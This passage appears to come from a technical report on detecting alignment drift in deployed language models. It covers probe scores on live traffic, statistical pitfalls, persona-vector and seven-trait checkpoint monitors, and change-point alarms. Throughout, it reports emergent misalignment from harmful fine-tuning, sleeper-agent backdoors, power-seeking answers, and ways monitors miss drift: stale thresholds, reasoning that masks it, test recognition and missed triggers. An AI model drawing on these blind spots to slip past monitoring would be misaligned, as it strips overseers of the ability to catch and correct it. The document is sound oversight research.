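The z of 3.2 also assumes that 100,000 conversations provide 100,000 independent pieces of evidence. In practice, an account tends to return to the same topics in the same language, so its scores resemble each other. Let m be the number of conversations per account and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same account. Each score then covaries with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

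design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The day's traffic is then equivalent to about 51,000 independent conversations, and z falls from 3.2 to about 2.3.

Large accounts make this much worse. When accounts differ in size, m is the average size of the account behind a randomly chosen conversation. Suppose one business customer sends 5,000 of the day's conversations and all other accounts send 20 each. Then m is 269, the design effect is 14.4 and z is only 0.8.

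An operator doesn't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error that estimates the dependence from the scores themselves:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²)·Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different conversations from the same account. If scores within an account are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they are identical, each account counts as one observation.

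Miller applied the formula to test sets with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases and found that the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Answers within a conversation are also related. Martorell and Bianchi found a median correlation of 0.50 between the scores at the start of consecutive answers, so an operator who counts every answer as independent will overstate the evidence.

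The clustered formula still assumes that different accounts vary independently, but a news event or a school holiday can move many of them together. Let τ be the standard deviation of this shared daily movement. For otherwise independent conversations, the variance of one day's average is τ² + 1/n, and only the 1/n shrinks as traffic grows. A τ of 0.01 is easy to reach, because it takes only typical daily swings of two points in the share of a topic that scores 0.5 higher. One day's z is then

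z = 0.01/√(0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.95

Only adding more days helps much. A test at the 0.1% level with 90% power needs about 21 independent days, and ten times the traffic would reduce that by less than two days. The next table compares the assumptions for the same invented drift.

| Assumption | Standard error of one day's average | One day's z | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent conversations | 0.0032 | 3.2 | 2 |
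| Accounts of 20, correlation 0.05 | 0.0044 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Shared daily movement of 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.95 | 21 |
| Both | 0.0109 | 0.91 | 23 |

Even 21 days may not be enough, because neighbouring days often resemble each other. If the shared movement has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, the test needs nearly two months. If the operator has to estimate the baseline average from a period as long as the test, the baseline and the test each need about 42 independent days.

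Scores can also move together because of the machines that run the model. Kaplan's behavioural scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. This evidence is weak, because the differences were no longer distinguishable from zero once Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position.

### Recalibration after an update

In Tsatsos's experiments, the AUC barely changed after an update, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by up to 35°. If the two classes formed equal round clouds and the direction between their centres rotated by θ, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 82% at 35°.

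The old probes did better than that on distilled models, which their developer had fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. By the square-root law, keeping 88% raises the number of conversations needed by only about 29%. Rotation alone is not a warning sign. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

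The threshold was less reliable. At the same default threshold, the old probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless prompts in the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% in the originals, even though AUC on the same benchmark changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

So the operator needs a new baseline after each update, but recording it from live traffic is risky because the baseline will then include any drift the update caused. In the running example, the new baseline average would be 0.01, and the monitor would treat the drifted model as normal from then on.

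It is safer to run texts with known labels through the new version. The scores on harmless texts give the new baseline, and comparing them with the scores on affected texts measures how well the probe still separates the two. These texts need to resemble live traffic, since the threshold that Tsatsos set on XSTest failed on another benchmark.

### Adjusting for topic, length and season

The simplest check is to compare the date of the shift with the dates of weight updates. If the scores moved when nobody had changed the weights, the model itself didn't drift, but a new system prompt, tool or sampling setting could be responsible. Only those who control the model can rely on this check, since others may not learn of every update.

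An operator can adjust for topic by stratifying, which means comparing each topic's average with its own baseline average and then combining the differences. One way to combine them is to weight each topic by its share of baseline traffic. Suppose a topic grows from 10% to 12% of traffic and its conversations score 0.5 higher than the rest. The raw average rises by 0.01, while the reweighted average stays the same and its standard error is still about 0.0032. But if the topic instead shrinks to 100 conversations a day and keeps its old weight of 10%, the standard error more than triples, and z for real drift falls to about 1.

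Weighting by today's shares avoids this problem. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) takes a similar approach. The operator names a context that may change, such as time of day or the share of each subpopulation, and the method tests whether the distribution of the data has changed for a given context, counting only contexts that occur in the new data.

Cobb and Van Looveren use the example of a camera that identifies animals. A batch of night-time images may contain only wolves and owls without causing an alarm, but a daytime batch shouldn't contain any owls. A standard permutation test shuffles the "old" and "new" labels freely, which would break the link between period and context. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore train a classifier to estimate from the context alone how likely an item is to be new, and reassign the labels with those probabilities.

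The method requires overlap, which means every context in the new data must also have been possible in the baseline. If the service launches in a new language, there are no earlier conversations in that language to compare with. Stratifying and reweighting have the same limit.

The operator also needs to know which topics the traffic covers. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a system used at Fiddler AI, a monitoring company where most of them worked. It converts texts into embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), groups the baseline texts into clusters, and tracks the share of new texts closest to each cluster. In their tests, sensitivity levelled off at six to ten clusters. That is enough to detect a change in the traffic mix, but clusters this broad make crude strata, because a health cluster could shift from questions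 about vitamins to questions about overdoses without changing size.

Adjusting for length is riskier because the model influences length. In Kaplan's experiments, an unmodified reasoning model almost never used up its token budget before answering. It did so at least once on 30% of the questions after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, and on 40% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. If drift makes conversations longer, comparing only conversations of equal length removes part of the effect the operator is looking for. Adjusting for features of the user's first message, including its length, is safer because the model hasn't yet responded.

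Topic adjustment still covers live traffic, but by design it leaves out harm that grows because a risky topic has become more popular. For example, if more users asked the fish-recipe model of Dubiński and colleagues about the sea, it would give more misaligned answers, but the adjusted average would not change. An operator who wants to detect both changes in the model and harm to its users should therefore track both the raw and adjusted averages.

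Seasonal baselines account for regular cycles by comparing probe scores from Mondays with those from other Mondays, and scores from nights with those from other nights. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) uses the camera example to show that a plain test of equality would raise an alarm at every step, because a batch of night images never matches a reference set that also contains daytime images. Suppose seasonal baselines cut the shared daily movement in the running example from 0.01 to 0.004. The test then needs about 5 days instead of 21, if the seasonal averages are already well known.

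A seasonal baseline takes many clean weeks to learn, and it doesn't account for one-off events or remove a steady trend like the one in M365 Copilot Chat. Updating the baseline continuously would let it follow such trends, but it would then absorb lasting drift too. If the baseline is always the average of the previous 28 days, the difference caused by the drift disappears after four weeks.

### Running the same inputs through both models

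Reference prompts remove changes in traffic altogether, because the old and new models receive identical inputs. They also improve precision. A prompt that scores high in the old model usually scores high in the new one, so subtracting the two scores cancels much of the variation between prompts. If the scores have a correlation of r across prompts, the standard error of the average difference is

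√(2(1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.95 and prompts that represent the running example's traffic, the operator needs about 21,000 prompts to detect the drift, compared with about 380,000 conversations from each version without pairing. If the operator instead chooses prompts to provoke the behaviour, and drift affects 20% of them, about 125 are enough.

These sample sizes are illustrative, but pairing also works in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons in controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller at the same statistical power, particularly when several answers are averaged for each question. Miller also recommends sampling repeated answers to reduce the effect of the model's own randomness, but advises against lowering the sampling temperature to do so, because that changes the behaviour under test. This randomness does not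 affect a probe that reads only the prompt.

The operator can also check the procedure by comparing a model with itself, which shows how much noise there is when nothing has changed. Kaplan had 40 model configurations answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, 2 of the 40 differences had a 95% interval that excluded zero, as expected by chance. Sequential tests can extend the paired comparison to a continuing stream.

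However, reference prompts do not reveal behaviour that appears only in live traffic. A reference set without maritime themes would have missed the fish-recipe model's misbehaviour, and one without the right trigger would miss a backdoor.

Models may also recognise a fixed set of prompts as a test. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest questions, though, these ratings had essentially no correlation with drift. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model might still behave differently with real users.

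Replaying a sample of live messages through both versions keeps the inputs current, but the operator has to keep the old model available and pay for the extra computation. Only the first message of a conversation can be replayed faithfully, because later user messages respond to the live model's replies. Sampling can also miss rare triggers. If a trigger occurs once a day, a random sample of 20,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations has an 80% chance of missing it.

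During a gradual rollout, the operator can instead assign live conversations at random to the old or the new version. Both versions then face the same mix of topics on the same days, and users respond to the version they are actually using. The comparison can still detect behaviour that appears only in live traffic, and daily changes in the scores cancel out if they affect both versions equally. However, it is less precise than a paired comparison. With 50,000 independent conversations a day for each version, detecting the running example's drift takes about eight days, and the comparison ends once all users have the new model.

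These comparisons between versions don't show whether a change in scores is harmful. A paired test is precise enough to detect even the harmless shifts in calibration that an update causes. Kaplan therefore compared a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with one fine-tuned, using the same settings, on correct answers to the same 6,000 questions. In one internal reading, the shift from correct advice alone was about twice as large as the additional shift from the harmful content.

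To build such a control, the developer needs to know what a harmless version of the training data would look like. That is possible in a deliberate experiment, but much harder when nobody knows which examples caused the problem. Customers of a closed model can't build a control for the provider's updates. Two training runs on the same data also differ by chance, so comparing a single pair of models may mislead. The control model usually serves no users, so the developer has to compare it on reference prompts or replayed messages, and may again miss behaviour that appears only in live conversations.

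## Do internal readings track alignment drift in fine-tuned models?

Researchers can test drift monitors on real models because they know how to cause drift on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

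Emergent misalignment is a good test case for diffuse drift because it needs no trigger and most answers stay normal. Several groups have tried to detect it without judging any answers. Their internal reading is the average position of a model's activations along a trait direction over a set of prompts.

### Persona vectors and sleeper-agent probes

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track changes in a model's character. A persona vector is a trait direction, computed much like a difference-of-means probe. To rebuild the vector for "evil", Nghiem and colleagues had each of their models write 1,000 pairs of responses, one evil and one helpful. They kept the coherent pairs that showed the intended contrast, then took the average activation on the evil responses minus the average on the helpful ones. After fine-tuning, they ran 20 prompts through the model and measured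 how far its average activation had moved along this direction.

The shift tracked behaviour. Across four models fine-tuned on datasets not used to build the monitor, it ranked dangerous versions above safe ones with an AUC of 0.939. But a monitor based on this one direction wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe versions and missed 3.7% of the dangerous ones.

Nadaf's experiments on one 14-billion-parameter model suggest why a direction found before fine-tuning can track the damage done afterwards. He had the model read the same text twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subject areas. When he removed these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random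 directions had no effect, and adding the shared ones to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

In this model, fine-tuning seems to use directions that already exist, which a monitor can find in advance. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than misalignment.

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes of 2024 are an earlier use of such contrast directions. They reached an AUC of 99.3% by comparing prompts with and without a trigger inside one model. That comparison isn't possible for diffuse drift, because every conversation after an update comes from the changed model. The "evil" vector is these experiments' closest equivalent to a sleeper-agent probe for diffuse drift, but its rate of wrong flags is much less impressive. Neither Nghiem and colleagues nor Kaplan applied Anthropic's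 own direction to their models. Nghiem and colleagues also leave deliberately hidden backdoors to future work, so it is unclear whether one monitor could detect both backdoors and diffuse drift.

### Seven readings at every checkpoint

Nghiem and colleagues wanted to check a model repeatedly while someone fine-tunes it. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they prepared five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations on each side, taken at the last token before the model starts to answer. With h⁺ and h⁻ as the two averages, the trait direction is

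d = (h⁺ − h⁻)/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives every direction a length of 1.

They computed the trait directions once, in the unmodified model. Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts through the current version of the model (a checkpoint) and averaged the activations to get h̄. The internal reading for each trait is h̄·d, where d is the trait's direction, and drift is the change in this reading since training began. Each reading is therefore the mean score, over the 115 reference prompts, of a probe with weights d and no offset.

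To learn which changes signal danger, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B three times on each of four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture with some compliance with harmful requests. At each of 624 checkpoints, the models answered 72 open questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For each model, they then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven changes. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

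The test used three other datasets and 468 new checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The next table compares it with simpler monitors on the same checkpoints.

| Input and method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
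| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector, linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector, random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Main axis of drift, random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the shift in any direction, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss, random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The main axis is the combination of the seven traits that explains most of the variation (78.6%) in drift between training runs. Movement along it mostly means lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. The axis doesn't capture some important differences. Two Llama runs with different profiles across the seven traits had moved equally far along it, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

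The number of directions matters less than it appears from the table, but the choice of directions matters a great deal, and the best choice differs between models. With linear regression, seven traits ranked checkpoints no better than the single "evil" vector. With a random forest, honesty alone missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, while harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness combined missed 29% (63 of 217), including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Seven directions for qualities such as formality and humour missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

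### How hard was the test?

The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent. When Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs, the 95% interval was 0.4% to 3.6% for missed checkpoints and 0.4% to 4.4% for wrongly flagged ones.

The new datasets also resembled the ones used to train the monitor. Two of the three were risky financial advice and subtly false professional advice, and the training data already included bad medical advice. When the researchers trained the monitor without the medical advice and tested it on that instead, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints on Llama and all of them on Qwen and Gemma.

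The calibration data doesn't have to cover subject matter similar to that of the runs being monitored. In another analysis, the calibration data gained a dataset about reckless sports and lost all the harmful advice. The monitor then missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports data it missed 68%, because the remaining calibration data had few or no dangerous checkpoints from three of the four models. An operator who has never seen a particular model go wrong therefore can't expect results close to the headline figures.

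Training on the third test dataset, number sequences with evil associations, did not make any of the four models dangerous. This dataset supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, and these were easy cases because the training barely changed the activations. The sports data allowed a harder comparison. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned each model separately on the reckless and the safe versions. Training on the reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, while training on the safe answers produced at most 0.5%.

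Training on the safe answers also shifted the readings. The shift was 72% as large as with the reckless answers on Llama, 65% on Qwen, and about a third on the other two models. Even so, the monitor missed only 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 2 of 216 safe ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the pattern of readings distinguishes harmful from harmless training. The monitor did worst on Qwen, where it missed 4 of the 8 dangerous checkpoints.

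Some of these errors may come from the behavioural test. With 72 answers, a misalignment rate of 6% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so many labels near the threshold depend on chance. All six missed checkpoints in the sports experiment had measured rates between 6.1% and 8.3%.

The share of flags that are right again depends on the base rate. In the main test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous and nearly 98% of flags were right. If only 1% of a developer's checkpoints were dangerous, about a third of flags would be right at the same error rates. That may be good enough if each flag only leads to a proper behavioural test.

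The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first flagged 4 before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint as the crossing and 4 after it. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The monitor does take fewer resources, because it needs no written answers and no judge. All five wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that crossed the threshold later, so stopping to investigate them might still have been worthwhile.

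### When the calibration no longer fits

A monitor trained on one kind of fine-tuning can fail on another, as the next table shows for the random forest. The alarm threshold was 6% throughout.

| Change from the calibration setting | AUC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New datasets only | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded system prompts for finding the directions | 0.984 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
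| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 0.931 | 21.7% | 0% |
| New model, Phi-4 (14B) | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.832 | 100% | 0% |

In several rows, the ranking still holds but the threshold no longer fits, as Tsatsos found for probes on single prompts. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved the readings to their final level within about 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. A lower threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have cut the misses from 21.7% to 8.9%. Recalibrating on the larger Qwen model's own training runs reduced its misses from 100% to 16.4%.

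Long harmless training causes the opposite error, false alarms. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, misalignment stayed below 6%, but an alarm on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They fixed this by including a long harmless run in the calibration and giving the monitor the number of training steps. It then caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long harmful run and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless ones for any model. Combining the step count with all seven traits was less reliable, and one such version flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints. Harmless movement is therefore likely to accumulate in a model that is updated repeatedly.

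The monitor never raised an alarm when training began from a model that was already misaligned. It measures change from the starting point, so it depends on that starting point being acceptable. Recalibration helped only partly. With the threshold raised to 22%, the recalibrated monitor still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

### Raising the dose of harmful data

Kaplan studied how far the readings and the answers move as the training data gets worse. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the same medical questions each time and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers, from 0% to 100%. He took the internal readings using Nghiem and colleagues' code and 115 prompts.

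He measured behaviour with his 30 self-interest questions, which ask whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs. He counted an answer as aligned only if it clearly refused the extra resources. Qwen3.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, so he asked the questions both with reasoning on and with it off. The table compares each model with the one trained only on correct answers.

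| Harmful share of training answers | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Fall in aligned answers without reasoning | Fall in aligned answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

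The answers followed the internal reading closely without reasoning, but with reasoning they hardly changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. At 75%, the reading had already made most of its shift, yet the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of the model trained on correct advice.

Kaplan had a classifier label the end of the model's reasoning. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model wasn't generally forming a selfish plan and then hiding it. A little reasoning was enough to prevent most of the fall in aligned answers. At 75% harmful data, allowing up to 256 reasoning tokens reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with repeated dots reduced it from 23 points to 15, although that result is less certain.

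One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so training on them mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning restores the influence of the model's original safety training. Kaplan suggests that fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation.

These results complicate the claim that internal readings track alignment. Kaplan took the readings on the prompt, with reasoning switched off, so it isn't surprising that they agree best with answers given without reasoning. He describes them as a measure of what the model has learned and warns against using them to predict what a reasoning model will say. For an operator who always leaves reasoning on, an alarm at the 75% dose would point to a risk that users don't yet encounter. Users would encounter it if someone later shortened or disabled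 reasoning to save money.

The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase, and its readings tracked its answers less closely than Qwen's did. At 75% harmful data, its power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, but aligned answers had fallen by only 19 of the final 31 points. The share of harmful medical answers was 26%, about half of its final 53%. The readings and the answers shifted together, but a reading near its maximum did not mean that behaviour had finished changing.

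Kaplan's paper is a single-author first version that covers two small models, with only one training run at most doses. Nobody has yet shown whether reasoning hides drift as much in larger models.

### Harmless training moves the readings too

Correct advice moved Kaplan's power-seeking reading for Qwen about twice as far as the harmful content then did. Yet the control model's answers did not become more self-interested.

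If the two shifts point the same way and add up, an operator who compares each new model with the unmodified one would find the harmless model about 67% of the way to the fully harmful one. A model trained on 25% harmful answers would be at about 73%, and one trained on 50% at about 83%. Without a harmless control, the operator can't know that the first 67% means little. The 67% is close to what Nghiem and colleagues found for Llama and Qwen in the sports experiment, although they measured the combined size of all seven shifts.

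Nadaf's work supports the same conclusion. He measured how strongly the first step of training pushes a model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Ordinary chat data pushed slightly harder than insecure code, with cosine similarities of 0.023 and 0.019 between the training step and the direction that most increases misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code presented as teaching material, so intent makes a difference when the content stays the same, but other influences were stronger across different kinds of content.

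Some of the movement in the readings of Kaplan's control model, which was trained on correct advice, may still reflect a real loss of safety rather than a false positive. With reasoning off, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified Qwen's, though Kaplan had not planned this comparison and tested only 35 requests.

The two studies agree on the remedy more than their headline results suggest. Both distinguish harmful from harmless runs by comparison. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor learns the typical pattern of each from labelled runs, while Kaplan trains a matched control. A single raw reading offers neither comparison, so it can show that a model has changed but not whether the change is harmful.

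### Training noise and prompt noise

Kaplan found that, at the 100% dose, two Qwen models trained from different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking and by 21% in corrigibility. Resampling the 115 prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. An error bar based on the prompts alone would therefore make a 20% shift look far too large to be chance, even though changing the seed can produce a similar shift.

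More prompts can't solve this, because the square-root law only reduces the part of the noise that differs between prompts. More training runs can. If 16% is a typical difference between seeds, the average difference between k harmful and k harmless models has a standard error of about 16%/√k. Detecting the 20% shift at the 25% dose, with the 0.1% significance level and 90% power used earlier, then takes

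k = (4.37 × 16/20)² ≈ 12

training runs of each kind. At the 50% dose, about two of each are enough. These are rough illustrations, because the 16% comes from a single pair of runs.

An operator who receives one new version of a model can't average readings over training seeds. The readings can show that this version differs from the last one, but any retraining might have produced a modest difference. Readings from known harmless updates of the same size would show how much variation to expect.

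### From reference prompts to live traffic

None of these experiments scored live conversations. Nghiem et al. and Kaplan took their trait readings on the same 115 written prompts, and Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison. Averages over such prompts behave differently from a stream of live scores.

A reading barely changes when the weights and prompts are fixed. Kaplan measured his fully harmful Qwen model three times on different machines, and the readings agreed to within 0.3 thousandths of the typical length of an activation vector, whereas the harmful content had moved the power-seeking reading by 43 thousandths. Live scores move every day, but a daily chart of this reading would stay flat until somebody changed the weights and then jump, so one careful comparison after each update is enough.

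The published averages suggest how the drift is spread across prompts. If the 1% to 3% from resampling is a standard error over 115 prompts, the shifts of individual prompts have a standard deviation √115 times as large, or about 11% to 32% of the average shift. If a share p of prompts shifts by the same amount and the rest don't shift at all, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average is √((1 − p)/p). For that ratio to be at most 0.32, p must be above 0.9.

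So harmful fine-tuning seems to move the activations on nearly every prompt, even neutral ones, although only some of the answers become misaligned. This looks more like a small shift in every score than a mixture of affected and unaffected conversations, so the mean would be the right statistic to watch. But we couldn't tell from a higher mean on live traffic how many users received a bad answer. These inferences depend on one model and on activations taken just before the answer. A probe applied to the answer itself might show a different pattern, especially if the model reasons first.

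The size of the effect on live scores is also unknown. The formula for the required traffic uses the shift in standard deviations of single-conversation scores, but both studies report shifts relative to the length of an activation vector. Nobody can tell from their figures whether a harmful update would move the average live score by one standard deviation or by 0.01 of one. By the square-root law, detecting the smaller shift would take 10,000 times as many conversations.

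There appears to be no published test of a change-point alarm, which watches a stream for a lasting change, on probe scores from live traffic. Kaplan's series of models could be used to run one without waiting for a real incident. An operator could record several weeks of conversations and replay their first messages through a model trained on correct advice, then, from a chosen day onward, through one trained on 25% harmful answers. The detection delay would be the number of days between the switch and the alarm. Repeating the test with a switch to a second correct-advice model, trained from another seed, would show whether harmless retraining also sets off the alarm.

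## How does a monitor raise an alarm on a continuing stream?

A change-point alarm has to work on scores that keep arriving, whereas the tests in the earlier sections assume that the operator collects a fixed number of scores and tests them once. At a 0.1% significance level, one test on a day without drift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, but an operator who repeats the test every day for a year has a 31% chance of at least one. At the 5% level common in research papers, a false alarm would come about every 20 days.

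Adding each day's scores to one growing sample and retesting it doesn't help. If the operator tests the accumulated scores at the 5% level every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five days and 19% after ten, and it approaches certainty as testing continues. The growing sample also makes late drift harder to detect. Suppose the running example's drift begins after 100 clean days. After two days of drift, the average over all 102 days is only 0.6 standard errors above the baseline, while the average of the last two days is 4.5 standard errors above it.

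### Run length and delay

A change-point is the moment at which the distribution of scores changes. Xie writes a monitor as an alarm time:

τ = the first t at which W_t > b

Here W_t is a statistic computed from all the scores up to time t, and b is a limit that the operator sets. The average run length is the expected value of τ when no drift occurs. The detection delay is the expected time from the change-point to the alarm, leaving out cases where a false alarm came first. Lowering b shortens both, so we can't judge a monitor by its delay without also knowing its run length.

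For the rules below, the chance of a false alarm is nearly the same in every batch of scores, so about 63% of false alarms come earlier than the average run length. For example, a monitor with an average run length of 93 days has a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first ten days.

Xie argues that deployed language models need this kind of statistical process control, long used in factories, because their users, tools and versions keep changing. She would first monitor what an outsider can record, such as prompts, responses and user corrections. She treats internal representations as an optional refinement because they differ from model to model and are often unavailable. Duan's finding that probes often lose accuracy after fine-tuning supports that caution. But the alarm rules work on any series of numbers, so an operator with access to the activations can monitor probe scores and refusal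 rates the same way.

### Four update rules

In the running example, suppose the operator averages the scores in batches of 10,000 conversations, which gives ten batches a day. Drift raises the average by 0.01, which is one standard error of a batch average. Let y_t be the difference between the average of batch t and the baseline average, divided by 0.01. Then y_t has mean 0 without drift and mean 1 with drift, and its standard deviation is 1 in both cases.

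A Shewhart limit, the oldest rule, looks only at the latest batch:

alarm if y_t > 3

Without drift, 0.135% of batches exceed the limit of 3 by chance, so the average run length is about 740 batches, or 74 days. After the drift begins, 2.3% of batches exceed the limit, so the delay is about 44 batches. The rule is slow because it ignores earlier batches, even though most of those since the drift began were also slightly high.

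The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps a fading memory of them:

z_t = λy_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}, starting from z_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when z_t exceeds L√(λ/(2 − λ)), with a slightly lower limit for the first few batches. A small λ gives the average a long memory. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 0.98, just below 1, the level the average eventually reaches under drift. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports a run length of 465 batches and a delay of 10.4 for a version of this rule that also detects falls.

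Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + y_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0, with an alarm if C_t > h

The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect, here 0.5. Without drift, each batch lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and the maximum with 0 keeps the sum from going below 0, where it would take longer to detect later drift. With the target shift, each batch adds 0.5 on average, so the sum takes about ten batches to reach h = 5. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) lists an average run length of 931 batches for this one-sided rule and a delay of 10.4 batches, or about 93 days between false alarms and about one day to detect the drift. The last batch at which C_t was 0 gives an estimate of when the drift began.

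The textbook chapter applies the rule to 15 simulated measurements, whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No single measurement crosses a limit of three standard deviations. Over the first five measurements after the rise, the CUSUM is 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 and 5.9, so it passes its limit of 5 on the fifth.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a batch is with drift than without it. For a shift of one standard deviation, the ratio is exp(y_t − 1/2), and the rule is

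R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})·exp(y_t − 1/2), starting from R_0 = 0, with an alarm if R_t ≥ A

The logarithm of the ratio is y_t − 1/2, which is what the CUSUM adds at each step when k = 0.5. Because the starting date is unknown, the CUSUM keeps the evidence for the date that best supports drift, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the ratios for all possible dates. Without drift, R_t grows by 1 per batch on average, so its expected value at the alarm equals the expected number of batches up to that point. Since R_t is at least A at the alarm, the average run length is also at least A.

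The next table gives the average number of batches until an alarm in the invented traffic. The first row shows run lengths and the others show delays. The figures for the limit follow from the normal distribution, and those for the two CUSUM rules come from SAS Institute's table.

| Prevalence after drift | Shift in y_t | Single-batch limit of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
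| No drift | 0 | 741 | 931 | 737 |
| 0.25% | 0.25 | 336 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 161 | 38 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 2% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The single-batch (Shewhart) limit does better than the CUSUM only when the shift is about three standard deviations. The chapter therefore mentions running the two together, though this shortens the combined run length.

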